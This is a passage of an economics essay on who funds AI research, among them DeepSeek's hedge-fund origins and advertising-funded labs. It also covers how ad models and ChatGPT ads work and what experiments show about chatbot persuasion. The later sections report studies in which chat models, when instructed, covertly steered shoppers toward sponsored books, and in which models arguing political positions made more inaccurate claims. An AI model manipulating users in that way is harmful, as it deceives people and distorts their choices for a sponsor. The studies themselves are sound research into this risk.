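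|---|---|---|---|
| From the 1950s | US military agencies | Image and speech recognition, self-driving vehicles | Largely, between rival states |
| From the 1980s | Quantitative funds | Predictions of prices | Mostly |
| From 1992 | Card issuers | Fraud detection | Against thieves, but society gains |
| From 1996 | Banks | Cheque reading | No |
| From the early 2000s | Search advertisers | Predictions of who will click | Partly |

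In the 1950s the US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network (a program made of simple connected units whose connections change with training). From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on a programme whose goals included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. States buy weapons for relative advantage, so an arms race can waste money as Tullock's contest does. But much of DARPA's $1 billion went to software that followed hand-written rules, and military agencies also paid for work not aimed at a particular enemy, such as speech recognition. Civilian public funding also mattered. In 2004, when few companies cared about neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small group led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

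The cheque reader came from Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, where Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes on American mail. In 1998 they reported that their system was reading several million cheques a day. A bank that saves money by automating cheque reading does not do so at another bank's expense. Its clerks may lose their jobs, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's objection to automation, but that has nothing to do with adversarial capabilities.

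Fraud detection is closer to the adversarial capabilities in question. Falcon, which the Californian company HNC Software launched in 1992, compares each card payment with the cardholder's usual spending and with past frauds. It models opponents in order to defend against them. The bank's gain is the thief's loss, but society is better off if stealing pays less. If thieves move to banks without the software, though, part of the first bank's gain comes at the expense of those banks.

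Quantitative funds, which trade on the predictions of mathematical models, are the clearest zero-sum buyers on the list. Investors together own the whole market, so their gains and losses relative to the market average cancel out. A fund that beats the average does so at other investors' expense, although its trading may make prices more accurate. Some of the funds' methods came from other fields. In 1993 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had led IBM's research on statistical translation, left for the fund Renaissance Technologies. They took their skills from language research into trading, which is the opposite direction from the carry-over claim.

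This history offers little evidence that zero-sum buyers dominated from the start. They look more important if "early" means the 2010s, when companies that depended on advertising revenue funded many of the largest AI laboratories. Whether that matters depends on what the advertisers were paying for.

### Money and demand

A market can affect research by creating demand, when customers specify what a system must do, or by providing money, when its profits fund work those customers never asked for. An advertiser who pays per click creates demand for a program that predicts clicks, and engineers then judge each version by how well it predicts them. If the company selling the ads spends its profits on predicting the shapes of proteins, advertisers have supplied only the money for that work.

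Only demand shapes capability directly, because it determines the test a system has to pass. Acemoglu's model covers this case, since its scientists profit from selling machines in the field where they work. It does not cover scientists whose salaries come from an unrelated business. That business's profits still affect how much research gets done and how soon, but whoever controls the profits chooses the direction of the research.

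We can tell the two apart by imagining that the customers disappear but the funding continues. The engineers who predict clicks would have to work on something else, while the protein researchers could carry on.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is an unusually clear example of AI development that was funded without demand for what it would produce. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund in Hangzhou that used AI to predict market trends. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project, which acquaintances saw as an odd hobby. A business partner recalled that Liang could not explain his plan beyond saying that it would change the game.

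Liang gave a fuller explanation in two interviews with the Chinese journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽). According to the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the fund had about 100 graphics chips in 2015, the processors developers use to train most AI models. By 2019 it had built a computer called Firefly I, with 1,100 chips, for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it put 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 chips. At the time of the interview, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000.

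Liang said that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing. He attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity about the limits of AI, and compared them to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. The fund was also ahead of commercial demand. Liang said that Chinese cloud companies did not build comparable systems until 2022, when developers of self-driving cars needed to rent them and could pay.

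The research had some connection to trading, as Liang also wanted to know whether a single framework could describe the whole financial market and whether such frameworks would apply more broadly. But High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023 because, Liang said, large language models had no direct connection with finance. DeepSeek's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and Liang said there was probably no commercial reason to pursue it. High-Flyer's research budget would help pay for the work, and Liang was willing to redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to charity each year. Venture capitalists were reluctant to invest because they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes.

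The second interview followed the release of DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model used a new version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, which needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. Liang told Yu that one young researcher had the idea and a team then spent months making it work. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (pieces of words), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and larger Chinese companies cut their own prices in response. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model. Liang said that the company lost little by publishing and earned respect, and that the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was holding it back.

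In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put the round at around 50 billion yuan and the company's valuation at about 400 billion. Liang personally supplied around 20 billion. A second round paused in July, partly because Liang was annoyed that comments from an investor meeting had leaked, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). By 20 November, company registration records showed that the new investors held 17.3% of DeepSeek at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global). DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised. Earlier reports put the amount at about 105.5 billion yuan, which fits the records, since 17.3%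 of 615.5 billion is 106.5 billion.

Liang Wenfeng's leaked comments are the best recent evidence of what DeepSeek is trying to build. Bloomberg had not verified them, but an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript to China's *National Business Daily* (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, "What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"). Liang called the company's consumer and business products by-products of its work on AGI. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, although Liang believed that customers would use almost as much if prices doubled. A company guided by what customers were willing to pay would probably have charged more.

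Trading profits are also an unreliable way to fund a laboratory. The Huxiu (虎嗅网) article *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reported that High-Flyer managed over 70 billion yuan and that its funds had returned 56.55% on average in 2025. Hedge funds commonly keep a fifth of their clients' gains, so that return on 50 billion yuan would earn the firm about 5.7 billion, more than five times the cost of Firefly II. But in July 2026, all nine High-Flyer funds with published results lost over 20%.

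### Other fortunes from advertising and trading

Google used advertising profits in much the same way, on a larger scale. Advertising brought in about $95 billion of its parent company's $111 billion in revenue in 2017. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Advertisers therefore indirectly helped pay for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

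Money and demand are harder to separate at Google than at High-Flyer. Google sells advertisements beside search results, and a program that understands language better gives better results, which attract more searches. In 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model its researchers had published a year earlier, to interpret searches. Advertisers had not asked for BERT, but their spending made better search more valuable. That indirect demand favoured understanding what people are looking for, which can help both the searcher and the advertiser.

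Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun in December 2013 to lead a new research laboratory. About $7.0 billion of the company's $7.9 billion in revenue that year came from advertising. The laboratory created PyTorch, free software that developers use to build neural networks, and in 2023 Meta released the Llama language models. Neither was a product for advertisers, although Meta's advertising engineers could use both.

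Trading firms have also bought stakes in AI laboratories. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, put $500 million into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had previously been a trader at Jane Street. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later found that Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' deposits, so some of the money invested was not trading profit. In 2024 the managers of the bankruptcy sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, and Jane Street was among the buyers. The shares carried no votes, and an investor without a vote has little power to specify what a model must do, though a laboratory that needs more money may still try to please its investors.

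Other Chinese quantitative funds have paid for AI research. Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) describes how they filled a gap left by cautious venture capitalists. Researchers at one fund, Ubiquant, helped reproduce the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model with rule-based reinforcement learning. Another, Renaissance Era, worked with research institutions on biomedicine. Some of the funds also develop language models for trading, so the same firm pays for the models and uses them.

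### Does the funder leave a mark?

A funder might shape a laboratory through its staff, habits and hardware, even without giving orders. DeepSeek inherited all three from High-Flyer. The fund lent it staff at the start, and many of the fund's original team had worked on AI. DeepSeek also adopted the fund's hiring policy, which favoured ability and recent graduates over experience. In 2024 its researchers could use as many chips as they wanted without approval, and bosses rarely assigned them tasks. These habits probably helped turn the young researcher's idea about attention into a finished model. They affect how well a laboratory does research, but they give it no obvious reason to work on persuasion or exploitation.

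Liang attributes DeepSeek's emphasis on efficiency partly to the scarcity of chips in China, since a more efficient design lets the company train a larger model on the chips it has. He also told investors that commercial companies have little incentive to make models much more efficient, because customers would then pay them less. The emphasis might also be a habit from trading, but a laboratory with the same shortage of chips and a different funder might well have made the same choice.

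Hardware is shaped even less by its buyer's purpose. The 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, which Liang credits with starting a new era in AI, ran on two graphics chips whose development gamers had paid for in order to play video games. Meta, by contrast, bought chips to compete for viewers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the company had fallen behind in computing power while building Reels, its answer to the video app TikTok. He decided to order enough chips for Reels and then double the order, and the extra chips later helped train language models. Competition for viewers therefore made Meta's general research possible sooner, but the chips did not make its language models any better at holding viewers' attention.

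Liang told investors that DeepSeek should work first on agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for writing software, and later on agents for finance and medicine. This order suggests that trading did not strongly shape DeepSeek's goals, since finance would otherwise rank high among them. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), another account of the meeting, Liang wanted the models to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, because he saw this as the fastest way to AGI. DeepSeek was in effect its own most important customer, and it wanted help with programming and research.

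Nearly all of this evidence comes from Liang, who was trying to attract researchers in 2023 and investors in 2026. High-Flyer could use DeepSeek's models for trading without telling anyone. Still, publishing DeepSeek's best models fits his account, because a fund that wanted an advantage over other traders would have had little reason to let its rivals download them.

The new investors may have more influence than the old fund did. An unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting, 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的"梁文锋谈话实录"（全文）* (2026), quotes Liang as saying that the founders never planned to get rich or take the company public, but that other temptations appeared once the sums became very large. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek has since begun preparing to go public. Its shareholders now include Tencent, Meituan and Xiaohongshu, which all sell advertising and could become customers for tools that make advertising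 more effective.

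## What has advertising money built?

Companies funded mainly by advertising have built very large AI models for their advertisers. Most of these models predict what individual people will click on or buy rather than compose arguments. Some of the same companies have recently begun training models to write the ads as well.

### How an ad reaches the screen

When someone opens an app, the company that runs it has a fraction of a second to choose among millions of ads. A fast, rough search first cuts the millions to a few thousand. A larger model then estimates how likely the person is to respond to each remaining ad. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids, and the company records what the person does next. That record becomes training data for the next version of the model.

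If three advertisers want the same ad space and the winner pays only if someone clicks, the auction ranks them by bid times predicted click rate.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal-kit company | $1.00 | 3% | $30 |
| Shoe shop | $2.00 | 1% | $20 |
| Bank | $5.00 | 0.3% | $15 |

The meal-kit company wins with the lowest bid. Under a common rule, it pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. That price is $20 divided by 30 clicks, or 67 cents, so the app earns $20 per thousand showings.

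Now suppose this person has been reading about marathons, and a better model raises the shoe shop's predicted rate to 4%. The shop's score rises to $80, so it wins and pays 75 cents a click. The app now earns $30 per thousand showings, although nobody has raised a bid. If each bid equals what a click is worth to the advertiser, the winner's gain rises from $10 to $50. The app and the winning advertiser therefore both profit from better prediction. But a click is worth $2 to the shop whether the runner would otherwise have gone without new shoes or bought them from a rival, so the auction does not distinguish Marshall's constructive advertising from the combative kind.

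### What the models learn

Engineers commonly train a click model to minimize a penalty. If the model predicted a click with probability p, the penalty is −ln p when the person clicks and −ln(1 − p) when they do not. Averaged over many showings, the penalty is lowest when p matches the true click rate. The model can lower it by estimating the chance of a click more accurately, but not by making the click more likely.

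Of the three adversarial capabilities, this is closest to opponent modelling, with the customer as the opponent whenever the ad works against their interests. It is a narrow version of the skill, because the model can learn that people with a certain history click on loan ads without representing why they want a loan or what might change their minds.

Ad systems select for persuasion. An advertiser uploads several versions of an ad, and the system shows the ones that get the most response. Until recently people wrote these versions, but *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a language model to write them. They used past click rates to build a program that scores ad text, then trained a small Llama model to write text with high scores. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the model's suggestions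 raised click rates by 6.7% compared with those of a model that only imitated good ads. In this case, advertising demand led Meta to train a language model to influence people, though only to get them to click, and only with a line or two of text.

### The size of the systems

Meta described its largest ad model, GEM, in an engineering post in November 2025. Its engineers train GEM on thousands of graphics chips, a scale they compare to that of large language models. GEM is too slow to run every time someone opens Facebook, so they use it to teach hundreds of smaller models that run instead. By Meta's account, GEM raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. For these gains, the engineers used 16 times as many chips as before and used each more efficiently, which gave them 23 times the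 effective computing power.

Another paper from Meta, *External Large Foundation Model* (2025), describes ad models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. This count is not comparable with a language model's, because most of the parameters in such ad systems are usually in lookup tables with a row for each user, ad or page, and each prediction uses very few of them.

These small percentage gains are worth a lot to Meta, which earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024. If advertisers' spending rose in line with conversions, a 3% gain would bring in nearly $5 billion a year, enough to pay for many chips and engineers. Meta's investment in this computing power supports the effort claim better than total advertising sales do, because it went toward prediction for advertisers rather than airtime or celebrities.

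Google has given fewer figures. It said in 2025 that AI Max, a tool that matches ads to searches the advertiser did not list, typically brings 14% more conversions at a similar cost per conversion. Its researchers have also adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to recommend videos on YouTube, which depends heavily on advertising. *PLUM* (2025) describes giving each video a short code that the model can treat like a word, then training the model on viewing histories. GEM also borrows from the design of language models. In both cases, techniques moved from general AI into advertising, which is the opposite of the direction the carry-over claim requires.

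### How much do ads change what people buy?

A conversion is a purchase that follows an ad, and the person might have made it anyway. Suppose each person in one group has a 10% chance of buying a product without the ad and a 10.5% chance with it. In a second group, the ad raises the chance from 1% to 3%. A system that ranks people by their chance of buying will choose the first group and record 105 purchases per thousand people, 5 of them caused by the ad. The second group would have produced only 30 purchases per thousand, but the ad would have caused 20 of them.

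The same problem makes simple estimates of whether ads work unreliable. Ad systems target likely buyers, so people who see an ad buy more than people who do not, even if the ad has no effect. Randomised trials avoid this by withholding the ad from a random part of its intended audience.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, compared the two approaches using 663 trials at Facebook. In the median trial, ads raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%. The researchers then tried to reproduce the trials' results from ordinary data, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. The better of their two methods gave a median increase of 24%, and the other gave 64%.

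The error was even larger at eBay. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that when the company stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. eBay then stopped its other Google ads in randomly chosen American regions. A simple comparison of spending and sales had put the return on those ads above 4,000%, but the experiment put it at −63%. The ads did bring in people who had rarely or never used eBay, as the informative view of advertising would predict, but most of the money went on regular customers, who would have come anyway.

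Trials like these are expensive because spending varies so much from person to person. Suppose customers spend an average of $7 each during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $70, and the ad adds 5%, or 35 cents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the ad had any effect, a trial needs about 1.25 million people, half of whom see no ad. If the ad costs 14 cents a person and the shop keeps half of each sale, it breaks even at 28 cents of extra spending. To show that the ad is profitable, the trial must distinguish 35 cents from 28, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 31 million. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large trials of real campaigns and found that the typical margin of uncertainty about the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

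This weakens the assumption, in the 2021 argument about persuasive AI, that feedback on persuasion is easy to get. It is easy to get if a researcher asks people for their opinions after a chat. In advertising, every showing of an ad tests a prediction, but testing whether the ad changed anyone's behaviour can take a million people. Systems built with advertising money have therefore had a much better training signal for prediction than for persuasion.

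Prediction still has some effect on sales. For *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran trials in which Meta chose audiences without data from advertisers' own websites and apps. For the median advertiser, the cost of gaining each additional customer rose by about a third.

### Who pays for free services?

Ads can harm people even when they work as the advertiser hopes. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that mixes entertainment with ads, from which users learn how much they would value a product. Some users are rational, but naive users think the ads are more informative than they are, so they become too optimistic about the product and buy too much of it. Their extra demand lets the seller raise the price, which hurts the rational users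 too. Both groups are worse off than if the platform charged a subscription.

In a simplified example of the mechanism, 100 users value a product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10, and a single seller can make each unit for $4. The seller earns the most profit by charging $7. Thirty people buy, and their purchases are worth $45 more to them in total than they paid. If ads then convince half of the users that the product is worth $4 more than it is, the most profitable price rises to $8.

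- The naive users buy 30 units instead of 15. On average they pay $8 for something worth $7 to them, so together they lose $30 instead of gaining $22.50.
- The rational users buy 10 units instead of 15, and their gain falls from $22.50 to $10.
- The seller's profit rises from $90 to $160.

The users lose $65 and the seller gains $70, so the ads mostly move value from the users to the seller. The extra $5 arises because the seller's high price had been keeping sales too low. Competition does not solve the problem in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, because the ads also weaken competition between sellers and between platforms. The harm is even greater if a platform can offer both an ad-funded plan, which attracts the naive users, and a subscription for the rest.

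The result depends on how many users are naive and how wrong they are, which theory cannot determine. Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) found in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* that products in targeted ads tended to come from lower-rated sellers and to cost more than alternatives in ordinary search results. That fits the model but does not show that buyers misjudged what they were getting.

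Defenders of advertising usually say that ads tell people about things they want and pay for services they would otherwise have to buy. *Putting ads in AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), takes this view. It calls the description of ads as exploitative "regressive" and argues that no AI company can reach billions of people on subscriptions alone. The firm invests in AI companies, but the point is still worth taking seriously because many users could not or would not pay.

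An experiment at Facebook, which has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads for years, also offers some support. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered users with and without ads money to give up Facebook. The median user wanted about $32 a month, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The sample of 53,166 people was large enough to rule out that ads typically reduce Facebook's value to users by more than about 10%. Several of the researchers worked for Meta. The experiment measures what people think Facebook is worth to them, so it would miss the harm in the model, where naive users do not realise that they are overpaying for advertised products.

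### Ads in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark in criticising the company's change of course. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, and help pay for both. OpenAI needed the money. The Next Web (2026) reported that April that only about 5% of more than 800 million weekly users were paying.

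Revenue from ChatGPT ads has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $1 billion by 31 August. It was $3 billion by early December, but that followed the Cyber Monday sales, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts it at $2 billion before the holidays. Even the higher figure is about 2% of Meta's 2024 ad revenue.

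The way advertisers pay has changed even faster and matters more for what OpenAI's engineers will build. At launch, an advertiser had to commit $200,000 and paid about $60 per thousand views. In May, OpenAI introduced bidding by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). By August, most campaigns either were charged per click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase, and advertisers were sending purchase data back to OpenAI. Within seven months, OpenAI had the kind of feedback that Meta's models train on. In February, OpenAI had described choosing the ad most relevant to the conversation, whereas its undated help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, refers to "expected relevance and outcomes".

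OpenAI explained the selection process in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises it:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Other programs check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and apply the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules.
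4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can remove an ad that is inappropriate or too late to show.

The ad then appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. Advertisers cannot see the queries that the system writes, and OpenAI does not plan to report which prompts triggered an ad, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

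The language model in the second step is still used to predict, not to argue. But its input is much more informative than a record of clicks, because people tell ChatGPT what they want, what they can afford and what they are worried about. OpenAI promotes this to advertisers as the product's strength. Sellers can also use the product against their rivals. i-SCOOP's blog post *How ChatGPT decides which ads you see* reports that a question about the delivery company DoorDash may bring up an ad for its competitor Grubhub, as has long happened in search advertising.

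It is less clear whether the ads work. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that "the problem came after the click". OpenAI's October figures, relayed in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), include both weak and strong evidence. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer than its average for search ads, but that figure counts everyone who bought after an ad, including any who would have bought anyway. For Dose, a wellness brand, a measurement firm reported a statistically significant increase in sales and estimated that 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers. OpenAI is also exploring experiments like eBay's, which compare regions with and without ads.

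### Can ads stay out of the answers?

OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that write replies, which makes it hard for a bid to change an answer directly. OpenAI also keeps ads away from topics such as mental health and politics, and reported in March that users' trust, by its own measures, had not changed.

Even with separate code, OpenAI has an interest in the conversation. More chats about shopping mean more places for ads, and OpenAI could encourage such chats by changing how the main model behaves for everyone. It promised in January not to optimise for time spent or put revenue ahead of users' experience, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT*. Outsiders could check part of this by asking the same questions from free and paid accounts, but that would not reveal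 a change that affected both.

Two newer products come closer to persuasion. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that since October, OpenAI has been able to rewrite an advertiser's headline to make the ad more relevant. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an agent that the business sponsors. If OpenAI or its advertisers use sales to train these agents, training will reward whatever the agents say that leads people to buy. Advertising money would then fund persuasion in conversation, which researchers have so far studied mainly in experiments with chatbots that promote products.

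Other developers have chosen differently from OpenAI. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), though it sells ads around AI-written search results. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of ads, and it mocked OpenAI's plans in its first Super Bowl campaign (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*). All four companies have much the same technology, so their choices probably depend more on who their customers are.

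### Would a tax change what gets built?

In *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu argued that automation and business models based on data and digital ads had overshadowed the aim of making machines useful to people. One proposed remedy is a tax on digital advertising. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggested a 50% tax on a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million. The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a tax on targeted ads that would rise with a company's size, to push platforms towards subscriptions. The welfare model of Acemoglu and colleagues also implies that an ad tax can leave users better off.

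Acemoglu's model of research gives a rough illustration, not an estimate, of how a tax could affect ad technology. If the tax permanently cut the reward for improving ad systems by 10% and σ were 2, ad technology would settle 19% lower relative to other technology with δ at 0, and 30% lower with δ at 0.2. If the tax cut the reward by half, the drops would be 75% and 90%, respectively.

Existing taxes are much smaller, and platforms can pass them on. Austria introduced a 5% tax on digital advertising in 2020, and Google added a 5% fee for ads shown there. Maryland's tax, passed in 2021, ranges from 2.5% to 10% and has been in litigation for years. When advertisers bear most of the cost, they may buy fewer ads, but the reward for better prediction falls by less than the tax rate.

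A flat tax on revenue would also do little to change the ad systems companies build. The ad that earns the most before a 10% tax still earns the most after it, so engineers would keep training models to predict clicks. The tax would work mainly by making subscriptions more attractive. Besides reducing demand for ad systems, it would leave companies less profit to spend on other research, and Google's advertising profits helped pay for AlphaFold. Much would also depend on how the law defined an ad. If it taxed ads but not commissions, a chatbot company could charge sellers a share of each sale instead, which would give it an even more direct interest in persuading users to buy.

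## How persuasive are chat models, and where does the ability come from?

Chat models can steer shoppers towards a sponsor's product, and in text conversations they change political opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Advertisers seem to have contributed little to this ability. Much of it comes from general skill with language and facts, and a model needs only an instruction to use that skill for a seller.

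### Selling books by chat

In April 2026, Princeton University researchers published *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a test of chatbots that promote products. They invited 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

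| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed the sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

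Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. Their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. Without labels, only 22% of the people facing a persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference to how often participants chose sponsored books. Instructing the models to persuade raised that rate by 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but participants were most likely to choose one when the model attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation and may partly reflect which participants were easiest to persuade.

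The labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors suggest a true effect between a 12-point fall and a 1-point rise, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly leave most of the steering in place. Customers may do better by changing their request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user can defeat an operator's instruction to favour sponsored products. The best wording cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models. A table presents the same few details for each product, which presumably makes it harder to undersell the alternatives.

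The stakes in the Princeton experiment were low. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a $1 bonus, and between 61% and 70% of each group did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction, since people stood by the choices they had been steered into. The result would also fit indifference, since people who don't much mind which book they get are easy to steer and lose little by being steered. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in the search group.

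The experiment found no measurable harm to customers, and the main losers would have been the publishers of the other books, which makes this an example of what Marshall called combative advertising. The experiment covered only one session and one kind of product, so it cannot show whether a chatbot could steer someone's choice of mortgage or whether customers would learn to distrust it. A real advertiser could also match products to customers instead of promoting books at random, which might make persuasion more effective.

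### What makes a model more persuasive?

Researchers have run much larger experiments on political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the side the model argued. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

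The design let the researchers estimate separately how much each change to a model added.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) |
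| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's view. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

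Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Personalisation, which many critics of political advertising fear most, had the smallest significant effect in the table.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and the extra claims were less reliable. About 81% of all claims were accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 points less accurate than the earlier version, while using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with about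 19% overall.

However, the loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Do other studies agree?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) appears to contradict these findings. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between models and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour). But the studies' results varied widely, and most of the models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Several studies used a single written message, which Hackenburg and colleagues found much less persuasive than a conversation.

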